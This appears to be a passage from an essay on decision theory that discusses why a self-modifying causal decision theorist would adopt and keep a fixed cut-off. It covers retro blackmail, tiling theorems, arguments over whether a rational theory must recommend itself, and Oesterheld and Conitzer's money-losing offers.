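A successor that turns away the third civilisation may have centuries in which to rewrite itself again, and it may come to know far more about decision theory than its parent did. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would still keep the cut-off. Their argument uses a problem in which keeping it leads to a much worse outcome.

### Retro blackmail

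In retro blackmail, the blackmailer is a researcher who has a copy of the agent's original source code. As before, his virus will cost each side $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he becomes confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this. After the researcher gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can turn itself into one that never pays. The researcher allows for this possibility in his prediction.

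If the agent were going to make the change, he could work that out from its original code. He would conclude that the agent wouldn't pay and would leave the virus alone, and neither side would lose anything. A CDT agent nevertheless declines the change.

It treats the choice of the "instance" in the researcher's reasoning as independent of its own. Let *p* be the probability that the instance declines the change. The researcher then releases the virus with probability *p* whatever the real agent does, and the agent's expected losses are:

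- If it stays able to pay: $100 million × *p*.
- If it becomes a refuser: $150 million × *p*.

By this calculation, the change has an expected cost of $50 million × *p*. If the agent is certain that the instance will become a refuser, *p* is zero and the agent is indifferent. If it has even a 1% doubt, the expected cost is $500,000 and the agent prefers not to change. The instance does the same calculation, so the agent has good reason to think *p* is high.

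When *p* is 1, the change costs the full $50 million, so by its own reckoning the agent comes out $1 million ahead if it prevents the change by paying the $49 million that Soares and Fallenstein mention. It would pay the same amount for any *p* above 98%. The researcher foresees this payment too, so he releases the virus and collects his $100 million. An agent that pays to block the change loses $149 million altogether, while one that would have accepted it loses nothing.

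Offering the change earlier doesn't help. Suppose the agent gets its chance on Monday, and on Tuesday the researcher steals its original code from an archive. Nothing the agent does on Monday, or at any time after it first runs, can alter the archived code. If he instead stole the code the agent was running on Tuesday, a change made on Monday would show up in it, and the agent would choose to become a refuser.

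Soares and Fallenstein present another line of reasoning. The instance comes from the agent's own code, so it will consider the same change and reach the same conclusion. If the agent makes the change, the instance will too. Anyone who reads the original code will foresee this, so nobody will try to blackmail the agent. If the agent declines, so will the instance, and the blackmail will go ahead. On this reasoning, the agent should make the change.

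Both arguments assume the same physical facts, including how the researcher makes his prediction. They differ over whether to hold the instance's choice fixed while varying the agent's own. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in the ordinary blackmail case, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that it still pays in this one. Besides being updateless, the agent would need a way of reasoning about counterfactuals in which the instance's choice varies with the agent's. CDT doesn't recommend switching to that way of reasoning, or adopting any decision procedure that would accept the switch.

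### Why descendants keep the same cut-off

Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of constructing counterfactuals. An intelligent agent has reasons to get better at pursuing its current target, but they see no reason for it to adopt a different one. An unmodified CDT agent's target changes over time, as in the four-step copying case. Rewriting itself at 7am stops these changes by permanently fixing the 7am counterfactuals. The successor then judges every proposal by the 7am calculation, including any proposal to adopt a new decision theory.

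Suppose a successor with a 7am cut-off expects to face three Newcomb problems. Omega will use a perfect scan from 6am in the first, 8am in the second and 10am in the third. At 9am someone offers to let the successor switch from its present code to either full LDT or the code an unmodified CDT agent would write at 9am.

| Code from 9am onwards | Takes one box when the scan is from | Expected change, by the 7am calculation | What the agent actually wins |
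|---|---|---|---|
| Present code | 8am and 10am | None | $2,001,000 |
| New cut-off at 9am | 10am only | −$999,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Full LDT | 6am, 8am and 10am | −$1,000 | $3,000,000 |

The successor keeps its present code. Moving the cut-off to 9am would give up the million from the 8am scan, which depends on what its parent wrote at 7am. Switching to LDT would earn it an extra $999,000, but under the 7am calculation the contents of the box in the 6am case are fixed, so the switch would only lose $1,000. The successor will reason the same way at 10am or in 500 years, and any agents it builds will inherit this reasoning, as Arbital describes.

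In this example, though, the successor would judge LDT to be only $1,000 worse. Anyone who wanted it to switch to LDT could get it to do so by paying it $1,001, since the payment would be an ordinary causal benefit. If the successor expected retro blackmail, they might have to offer more than $50 million. So the limit can be removed if someone has a reason to pay the successor to switch, but the art lovers could not make such an offer because no payment from them would arrive.

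Rewriting may also make the agent harder to persuade. An unmodified CDT agent might read an argument like Carlsmith's and change its mind about what makes a choice rational. But a rewritten agent follows a policy for all situations, including the one where it has just read a convincing argument for LDT. A parent that is certain of CDT expects that an agent instructed to follow such arguments would lose money whenever a forecast was made before the rewriting, so it has a causal reason to leave that instruction out.

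### The best time to change

An agent that expects to meet predictors should change early, because its descendants inherit the cut-off. Suppose someone scans the agent every day, and each scan will later be the basis for a Newcomb problem. If the agent could change on Monday morning but waits until Friday morning, four more scans will predate the cut-off and so be ignored. On Monday, the agent calculates that waiting would cost it 4 × $999,000, or nearly $4 million. By Friday it regards the four forecasts as fixed, so it doesn't try to recover the money.

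The agent can change early without much preparation, because it can adopt the general rule of doing whatever it would have committed itself to at that moment and leave the calculations for later. A better reason to wait is that the rule also fixes the probabilities the agent will use, and a young agent's probabilities may be poor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski raises this problem for updateless agents with limited computing power. Logical induction is a formal model of how such an agent could revise its beliefs as it works things out. Under this model, the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to think.

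An agent can sometimes keep its early probabilities fixed and still use later evidence. In Demski's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. On heads Omega asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay.

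In the first version, a policy chosen while knowing nothing about the bias still makes full use of the evidence. An agent that changes early mainly risks being wrong about which kind of problem it will face, or about how much weight to give to possibilities that it later rules out. Demski says it is not yet clear how to get the same flexible behaviour when the agent is uncertain about the results of computations. An agent that expects many scans soon would probably lose more by waiting a day than it would gain from a day's thinking, while one that expects its first predictor in a hundred years has time to think first.

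Changing itself sooner does not help an agent if someone else already has its original code. Soares and Fallenstein warn that anyone with access to this code can put the agent in a Newcomb-like problem that began in its causal past. The agent can still try to destroy copies of the code, but only those within its reach. If it is sure that somebody will otherwise use the last copy to extort $100 million, it would pay up to that amount to destroy that copy in time.

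The programmers are in a better position because they choose the code before anyone can archive it. If they wait, they may be unable to repair the damage. Suppose they turn the agent into a refuser a year after the theft, and the researcher can foresee the agent's changes to itself but not the programmers' changes. He will predict that the agent will pay and release the virus, and the agent will refuse and lose $150 million. A late repair protects the agent only from blackmailers who foresee it or find out about it.

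Old scans may matter less as time passes, since a predictor that wants an accurate forecast will usually prefer a recent scan. After a few centuries, nearly everyone the successor deals with may be reading code written after 7am, so its losses on Newcomb problems would be small. Time does not help in the same way with a civilisation that no signal will ever reach.

### Starting from a different theory

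Followers of EDT would also want to change themselves. Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT "suffers from similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons". They do not work this out, but their example of *evidential blackmail* shows how it can happen.

An agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains these rules but not which of the two cases applies.

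An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But paying cannot prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, the agent can compare the expected losses from two policies:

- Paying: 99.6% × $100 million + 0.4% × $150 million = $100.2 million.
- Refusing: 0.4% × $150 million = $0.6 million.

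The EDT agent would therefore change itself to refuse to pay if it considered the matter before the message arrived, but it would no longer want to afterwards. A CDT agent never has this problem, because it refuses to pay in any case.

EDT's successor would differ considerably from son-of-CDT. An EDT agent offered the chance to become a refuser before any retro blackmail has begun can accept, because it can treat its own acceptance as evidence that the instance accepts too. It can also write a policy of giving to the art lovers if choosing that policy is good enough evidence that they will give. For the same reason, its successor could trade with partners it cannot affect.

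But Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that this successor also has a limit. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game in which each player can cooperate by paying $1 to send the other $10. One available program always defects. The other is an updateless version of EDT that cooperates if its cooperation is strong enough evidence that the other side will too. Alice follows EDT and thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will pick the updateless program. If she picked it too, her program would treat itself as closely correlated with Bob's and calculate an expected gain of about $4 from cooperating and about nothing from defecting.

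Alice herself believes that her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob picks or what it will do. She therefore expects a program that cooperates to cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so she picks the one that always defects. Finnveden concludes that EDT's successor would help those its *parent* was correlated with when the parent made the change, and would ignore its own correlations. He suspects that this holds generally, as long as neither side can predict or observe what the other chooses. If each could see which program the other had picked, Alice would do much better with the updateless one.

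The successor would also keep looking for evidence about its parent's correlations. If it learned after a century that a distant civilisation had been thinking along the same lines as its parent at the time of the change, it might start to help that civilisation. Son-of-CDT would ignore the discovery, because its parent's decision to rewrite itself had no effect on that civilisation.

An agent that is undecided between decision theories would pass some of this indecision on to its successor. Suppose it is undecided between CDT and LDT, and a predictor can work out what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem but not which theory the agent will choose. The predictor has already guessed and filled the box accordingly. The agent's later choice of LDT does not change the guess, and the predictor never modelled the reasoning behind that choice. Taking one box against this predictor therefore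 costs the agent $1,000 and gains it nothing.

If the agent can write any code, it will write LDT with an exception for forecasts made while nobody could tell which theory it would choose. An agent that had always followed LDT might take one box when faced with such a forecast, because the forecast depended partly on what LDT recommends. So even an agent about to accept LDT may have no reason to adopt pure LDT, and could end up with a successor that has its own cut-off.

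### Which properties survive self-modification

The formal work on these questions mostly looks for agents that would *not* want to change. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, treats an agent as a series of "agent-moments", each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if agents with those properties are not motivated to change them.

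The paper's simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, an updateless theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy looks the same from outside but involves none. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then behave as the altered robot would have. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour, which rules out beings like Upsilon. Under that assumption the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

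This theorem and the others in the paper do not cover CDT. They use conditional probability to evaluate a policy, as EDT does, and the formalism deliberately does not represent time or causation explicitly. The paper says that CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem, and that CDT agents, like EDT agents, cannot credibly commit to costly threats.

But the same proof seems to work for son-of-CDT, which also ranks whole policies by a single measure, the one its parent used at 7am. If a policy's value by that measure depends only on outward behaviour, no policy that includes further self-modification can beat the best policy without it. The inheritance of the cut-off would then be a special case of tiling. An agent could also pass the test without being a good trader, since an agent that refuses every distant partner may see no reason to change.

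Demski finds the theorem for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. Realistic agents have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises. The paper therefore turns to UDT 1.0, which chooses its response to each observation separately. This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it knows which attempt it is on and expects its other self to press red, it will press red too.

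The paper has to assume that such coordination failures do not occur in order to show that UDT 1.0 tiles. The most developed version of the proof also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and that the agent knows how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski compares the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. He describes the results as mathematical sketches.

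The later paper *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes some of these assumptions, allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its future choices. If the error is at most ε and the other assumptions hold, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average preference shrinks towards zero for an agent that learns from experience. One version of this result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions forever, though less and less often. The theorems still cover only UDT 1.0 and modifications that change a single response.

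Demski has been trying other approaches. In notes for a sequel called *Communication & Trust*, Demski (2025) tries to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate, but he reports that his first informal proof sketch was incorrect. His stream at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, studies trust between agents that do update on what they learn. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, the stream represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another, and examines when one should trust the other.

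Few people work on these problems. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for co-workers that he wrote before *Understanding Trust* came out, Demski said he knew of no one else who had worked on tiling and still did. He also thought the requirement ruled out most existing decision theories. But ruling out CDT only shows that a CDT agent would want to stop using it. An agent that does so becomes son-of-CDT, which may well meet the requirement.

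Research on self-modification outside decision theory does not settle whether a later change could remove the limit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a rational agent that can rewrite its own policy and goals would preserve those goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies classical results about what programs can compute to an agent that must verify a proposed modification before adopting it. Even if Son-of-CDT had all its parent's goals and could verify every modification it considered, it would still turn down LDT, because it would expect the change to lose money whenever a forecast was made before the cut-off.

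## Whether wanting to change counts against causal decision theory

Son-of-CDT would keep its own code, but an ordinary CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would not. Some decision theorists think this shows that CDT is mistaken. Their argument is:

1. A CDT agent that expects Newcomb-like problems, and is able to rewrite itself, would replace CDT with another procedure.
2. A correct theory of rational choice would not advise its own followers to replace it.
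3. So CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

Causal decision theorists can accept premise 1, at least when the predictor has yet to gather its information. They dispute premise 2.

Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision, so one can ask what a method recommends when applied to that choice. Meacham warns that even a good rule will sometimes recommend a different one for reasons that don't count against it. Someone who cares about everyone's happiness now, but expects to care only about money later, would prefer her later self to follow a rule that still promotes happiness. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will soon forget it, would prefer a rule of always betting on heads. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to keep their values, learn from evidence in the normal way and stick to their rule.

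Even for these agents, CDT does not always recommend itself, and this can happen without a predictor. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 units to her. Each piece makes Eve a little better off whatever she does with the others, so she accepts every one and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. She would have done better as the kind of agent that stops after 100 pieces.

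EDT has the same trouble. An EDT agent also eats the whole apple if it treats its choices about the pieces as independent. It does badly in Newcomb's problem, too, when both boxes are transparent. It takes both boxes once it sees what is in them, and since the predictor foresees this, it usually gets only $1,000. So premise 2 would rule out EDT as well as CDT.

### Hiring an assistant and sending him away

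Arbital has an example that makes the CDT agent's change of mind look especially foolish. Before Omega arrives, the agent pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind. If the agent later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away for another $100, it pays again, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

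If Omega did foresee it, the agent collects $1,000 but has paid out $200, which leaves it with $800. It would have had $1,000 if it had never hired anyone, and $999,900 if it had been an agent that would keep the assistant and Omega had foreseen that. Its goals don't change between the two payments. Arbital compares the agent to people who pay $1 to throw a switch and then $1 to throw it back, which behavioural economists regard as a sign of irrationality.

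However, Oesterheld and Conitzer, who criticize CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), think a causal decision theorist can easily justify this kind of reversal, because by the second payment the agent can no longer affect what is in the box. They add that an evidential decision theorist would be hypocritical to object. With transparent boxes, an EDT agent will pay to commit itself before it sees the contents and will want to escape the commitment afterwards, because its choice is then no longer evidence about what the boxes contain.

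Arbital also objects that a causal decision theorist ends up with two theories where one would do. CDT describes rational decisions, and a separate theory describes the complicated algorithm that a rational agent would force on its future self. The second theory gives a special role to the moment when the agent rewrites itself. Arbital compares this to a rule that people should weigh evidence normally, except on matters involving Fred from accounting, where they should believe whatever Fred says.

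The comparison goes too far, because there is no reason to trust Fred, whereas the successor has a causal reason for ignoring older scans. But the cut-off depends on when the parent happened to get access to its code, which would be a strange thing for a principle of rational choice to depend on. A causal decision theorist doesn't have to defend the successor's way of choosing as a principle of rational choice, though. They can treat the successor as equipment, like the assistant with the gun, that a rational agent has good reason to acquire. This arbitrariness is a problem mainly for someone who thinks the successor itself chooses rationally.

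### Rational reasons to become irrational

The best-known defence of this attitude comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out and would do better to leave. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

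If Parfit is right, premise 2 is false. A theory can imply that someone should take the drug and still be correct about which acts are rational. On this view, a successor that turns down $1,000 acts irrationally, and it does so because its parent had a good reason to make it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's distinction between cultivating a disposition and acting on it supports the same reply. A theory of rational acts has to evaluate the act of acquiring a disposition, but that act can be rational even if some of the acts the disposition leads to are not.

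Defenders of LDT see a difference between the two cases. The robber gives up because the man has lost his reason, and no clear-headed act would have had the same effect. Omega doesn't care about the agent's state of mind. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, an agent only needs to predictably take one box to get the million, and it can do this while thinking clearly.

James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) answers a more personal form of the challenge, in a passage that Arbital quotes. Rachel follows CDT and has taken the $1,000. Irene refused it and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says yes, because she would have been better off as the type who refuses. But she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The psychologist who made the prediction knew that Rachel was the type to take the $1,000, so that was the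 most she could get.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), had already given much the same answer to the taunt in the title. He says that those who take both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the riches were reserved for the irrational. A reader's comment on Arbital stresses that Lewis agrees that people like Irene win. On his view, they end up richer because the predictor rewarded them in advance for an irrational choice. In *Riches and Rationality*, a character called Chloe tells her one-boxing rival that it's unfair to compare their winnings when one of them had more money in front of her.

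Lewis asked whether EDT's followers must at least accept that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. He tried to force them to admit it with a case in which the predictor leaves a million only for people who make the choice that EDT considers irrational. But once the predictor announces this, making that choice becomes the best news an agent could get, so EDT recommends it. The case is impossible because the same choice would have to be both rational and irrational by EDT's standards. EDT's followers can therefore consistently deny that irrationality ever gets a large and foreseeable reward, while CDT's followers can consistently say that it does. Lewis calls this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also concludes that comparing winnings leaves the debate unresolved.

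Arbital's reply to Rachel does not rely on premise 2. Rachel says she can do nothing now to change her type. Arbital answers that her type consists in how she decides in cases like this one, and she is deciding now. It borrows an illustration from Gary Drescher, in which a person who raises a hand today settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to that hand going up. Rachel could accept this and still see no reason to leave the money, because settling a fact about the past is different from causing it. The original disagreement between CDT and its rivals is about whether that difference should matter to a choice, and Rachel's regret does not help to resolve that disagreement.

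### Alphabetical Decision Theory

A decision theory can be absurd even if an agent that follows it would never want to change. Arbital's example is Alphabetical Decision Theory, under which an agent chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Such an agent would choose Alphabetical Decision Theory over Causal and Logical Decision Theory, but it would also choose arsenic over bread.

This doesn't refute premise 2, which requires a correct theory to recommend itself but allows incorrect theories to do so too. But it shows that passing the test is only weak evidence that a theory is correct. Son-of-CDT also passes, and its stability is no better evidence that it is rational.

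Problems that punish the followers of a named theory are a more serious difficulty. Suppose some theory T is correct, and Arbital's Omicron hits anyone who follows T with his sledgehammer. If T gives any weight to being hit, it will recommend adopting another theory, and its followers will have a good reason to switch to a worse one. This could happen to LDT or EDT as easily as to CDT, so premise 2 is false as it stands. Only a theory that ignores the consequences of adopting it, as the alphabetical one does, could recommend itself in every possible world.

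### Which problems are fair

Critics of CDT therefore restrict premise 2 to fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. This excludes Omicron and the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, who rewards people according to what they would do in a different problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since Omega fills the box for anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, functional decision theory never recommends changing to another theory in fair problems.

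Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the definition needs work. Suppose that someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what each player does, but Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent called Carl might win. This seems unfair to Fiona. A better comparison would be between her result in this game and Carl's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts as Carl does. But they have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

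Causal decision theorists can also use a narrower standard, described on Arbital, by which a problem is fair to an agent if the results depend only on its physical act, and not on anyone's predictions of that act. Newcomb's problem is unfair by this standard. The hitchhiker's problem is too, unless she can control her face. A causal decision theorist might say that the driver is responding to the hitchhiker's expression, which an ideal agent would control like any other part of its body. Arbital replies that real people can't fully control their faces, so their expressions in the desert reveal what they would do in town, and that a problem can include this fact without being unfair.

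Each standard comes close to assuming the answer. If payoffs in a fair problem may depend only on physical acts, Newcomb's problem can't serve as a fair problem where CDT recommends its own replacement, and premise 1 loses most of its support. If payoffs may also depend on predictions, CDT fails the test, but someone who thinks a rational agent should ignore what it cannot cause has no reason to accept a test that rewards agents for being predictable. Arbital gives a reverse example, which singles out LDT. Two days ago, Omega would have bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm were one that picks up a certain $20 note. A CDT agent picks up the note and sees nothing unfair, because as far as it can tell, an LDT agent would get the same result from the same physical act.

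Eve's apple is harder for a causal decision theorist to dismiss as unfair, because nobody predicts what she will do and the outcome depends only on which pieces she takes. If we accept the case, then CDT's followers would rather be following another rule in at least one problem that is fair by CDT's own standard. But the case requires infinitely many decisions in two minutes, and one might reasonably attribute the trouble to the infinity instead of the theory.

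### Judging plans instead of acts

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say that Eve's trouble comes from being unable to bind herself. If she could commit to stopping after some finite number of pieces, standard decision theory would allow her to do so. They conclude that the theory is sound, and that rational agents who lack this ability can be exploited in certain situations. On this view, an agent that can bind itself need not give up CDT.

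Meacham rejects this defence, pointing out that it would help EDT much more than CDT in the argument about winnings. In a betting game due to Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if the agent has been told it will win and loses less if it has been told it will lose. It can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

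If both agents can bind themselves beforehand, the EDT agent also commits to betting on the Yankees and does just as well as the CDT agent. But a CDT agent that can bind itself still does badly in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. So if we count only the failures of agents that can bind themselves, defenders of CDT lose their best example of EDT doing worse, while this version of Newcomb's problem is still an example of CDT doing worse.

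Meacham's main objection is that an agent with the power to bind itself faces a different problem. To say that Eve would be fine if she could commit is to say that she would be fine in another situation. The defence might still work if no rule could help an agent that lacks this power, because nobody can blame a theory for failing to do the impossible. But Meacham describes a rule that can, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It gives each complete strategy *S* the value

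CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, iu is the agent's *initial* utility function, and ic(*w* : *S*) is its *initial* probability for *w*, on the assumption that it follows *S*. The assumption can be causal or evidential. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. In other words, it acts as it would have bound itself to act, whether or not it ever had the chance.

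The causal version closely resembles son-of-CDT with the cut-off at the start of the agent's existence, but Meacham treats following the strategy as a candidate for what is rational, not as a useful kind of irrationality. The agent also doesn't have to rewrite itself, so it no longer matters when it got access to its code. One still has to choose a starting point. Meacham is uncomfortable relying on the first beliefs an agent happened to have, and prefers the probabilities it ought to have with no evidence at all.

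Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same difficulty with a similar rule that they call policy-CDT. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT means following the policy that looked best before the first decision, the agent takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it would have taken both boxes.

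David Gauthier's view lies between Meacham's and the standard one. He argued for evaluating plans instead of single decisions in Newcomb-like problems. As Meacham describes them, proposals like Gauthier's require more of an agent than cohesive decision theory does, such as plans, willpower or an earlier commitment. But if Eve had planned to stop after 100 pieces, Gauthier's view would require her to stop, while cohesive decision theory only permits it. On such a view, an agent acts rationally when it carries out a good plan, even if another act would have better effects. Parfit's distinction between a rational cause and its irrational result would then not apply to the successor.

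### Two offers that cost a CDT agent money

Rachel can say that she made the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for cases where a CDT agent could keep all its money but chooses to lose some.

In *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

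Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents on average. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

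The seller can make money with any accuracy above 50%. If her predictions were right 55% of the time, she could put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but the seller would make 5.5 cents on average.

The second case turns this into a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box, and he treats that future choice like any other event, so he expects it to lose him 25 cents. He pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing on both days.

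The defence that worked for the hired assistant doesn't apply here. In that case, the agent lost its influence over the box between the two payments. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller had already made her prediction on Sunday. His attitude changes only because he now faces a choice that was previously in the future.

Rewriting itself helps the agent only if it does so before the seller's prediction on Sunday. Under the policy formula, a successor adopted on Saturday buys nothing and loses nothing, because its policy affects the prediction. If the agent instead chooses a policy on Monday, it treats the prediction as fixed, so it chooses to refuse the cancellation and buy a box. If the seller predicted this as accurately as before, the successor loses 25 cents on average, 5 cents more than the agent would have lost without rewriting itself.

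### How a causal decision theorist might respond

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss several possible defences, including that the seller could not predict a proper CDT agent. But a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and people are fairly predictable too. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

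The buyer might toss a coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller could not predict the toss, he would gain 50 cents on average. However, CDT never gives him a positive reason to prefer the coin, and the seller can leave both boxes empty if she sees him toss one. Yudkowsky and Soares show how little a CDT agent values being unpredictable. In their example, Death can predict perfectly whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. Someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1, which would give it a 50% chance of escaping. The agent turns the coin down because, when it evaluates each city with Death's location held fixed, one of them seems to offer at least a 50% chance of escape without the coin.

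Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, defends CDT in a related case, Psycho Button. Pressing a button will kill all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 units to the agent if it isn't a psychopath and −90 if it is, and the agent believes that only a psychopath would press. The more it leans towards pressing, the more it suspects it is a psychopath, and the worse pressing looks. Schwarz says CDT recommends a state of indecision here rather than either act. In this state, the agent is 10% inclined to press and the two options seem equally good.

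The same approach would make the buyer in *Adversarial Offer* equally inclined towards each box. But each box would then seem to have a 50% chance of containing $3, so buying either would still look 50 cents better than buying nothing, and he would buy one. Schwarz suggests that in such cases a chancy process below conscious reasoning may select the act. Whether the buyer loses money then depends on whether the seller can predict that process.

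A causal decision theorist could also accept the losses and deny that they matter. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give arguments based on such money-losing schemes, especially when the schemes involve several choices over time. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are also based on such schemes, so it would be odd to accept those arguments and dismiss this one. They also point out that a person can dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody is likely to set it up, whereas anyone who can predict a CDT agent has a financial incentive to set up *Adversarial Offer*.

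The most promising repair they mention is to let the buyer consider several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. On one distribution box 1 is probably empty, and on another box 2 is, so he buys neither. An agent that reasons this way still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better by $1,000 on every distribution. This would change CDT substantially but keep its central idea that an agent should never choose an option that does worse than another whatever the rest of the world is like.

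### What each side concludes about acausal trade

That repair would not make an agent any more willing to trade with the art lovers, because giving leaves it 1 unit worse off however likely they are to give. So someone can accept that Oesterheld and Conitzer have found a real fault in CDT and still think that refusing the 100-for-1 exchange is right.

The argument from self-recommendation doesn't lead to acausal trade either. It treats a CDT agent's preference about what to become as evidence against CDT, but the agent prefers to become son-of-CDT, which also turns the art lovers down. To argue for LDT, a critic needs a further reason, such as Arbital's claim that LDT is simpler or Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it does better in all fair problems.

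A causal decision theorist can say about trading civilisations what Rachel says about Irene. It would be good to have a partner that gives, but an agent with such a partner should still keep the 1 unit. The theorist can also recommend building ships that will help each other, because that one act causes both gifts. Defenders of LDT think that refusing to give is a mistake, and that an agent that rewrites itself under CDT passes the mistake on to its successor. They think the agent should have used LDT all along, and so would not have needed to rewrite itself.

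The intermediate views support some of these deals. If it is rational to carry out a good plan, then the ships act rationally when they give, and so does the hitchhiker who pays her driver. The causal version of cohesive decision theory has the same implication, but it doesn't recommend giving to the art lovers, because no strategy the agent follows will affect them. The evidential version could recommend it if following such a strategy would be good enough evidence that the art lovers give too. Meacham also mentions a natural extension, for those who think that all rational agents should start from the same probabilities, in which a single "global" strategy covers every possible agent. Two civilisations that followed the best global strategy could cooperate without contact, because each would be doing its part in the same plan.
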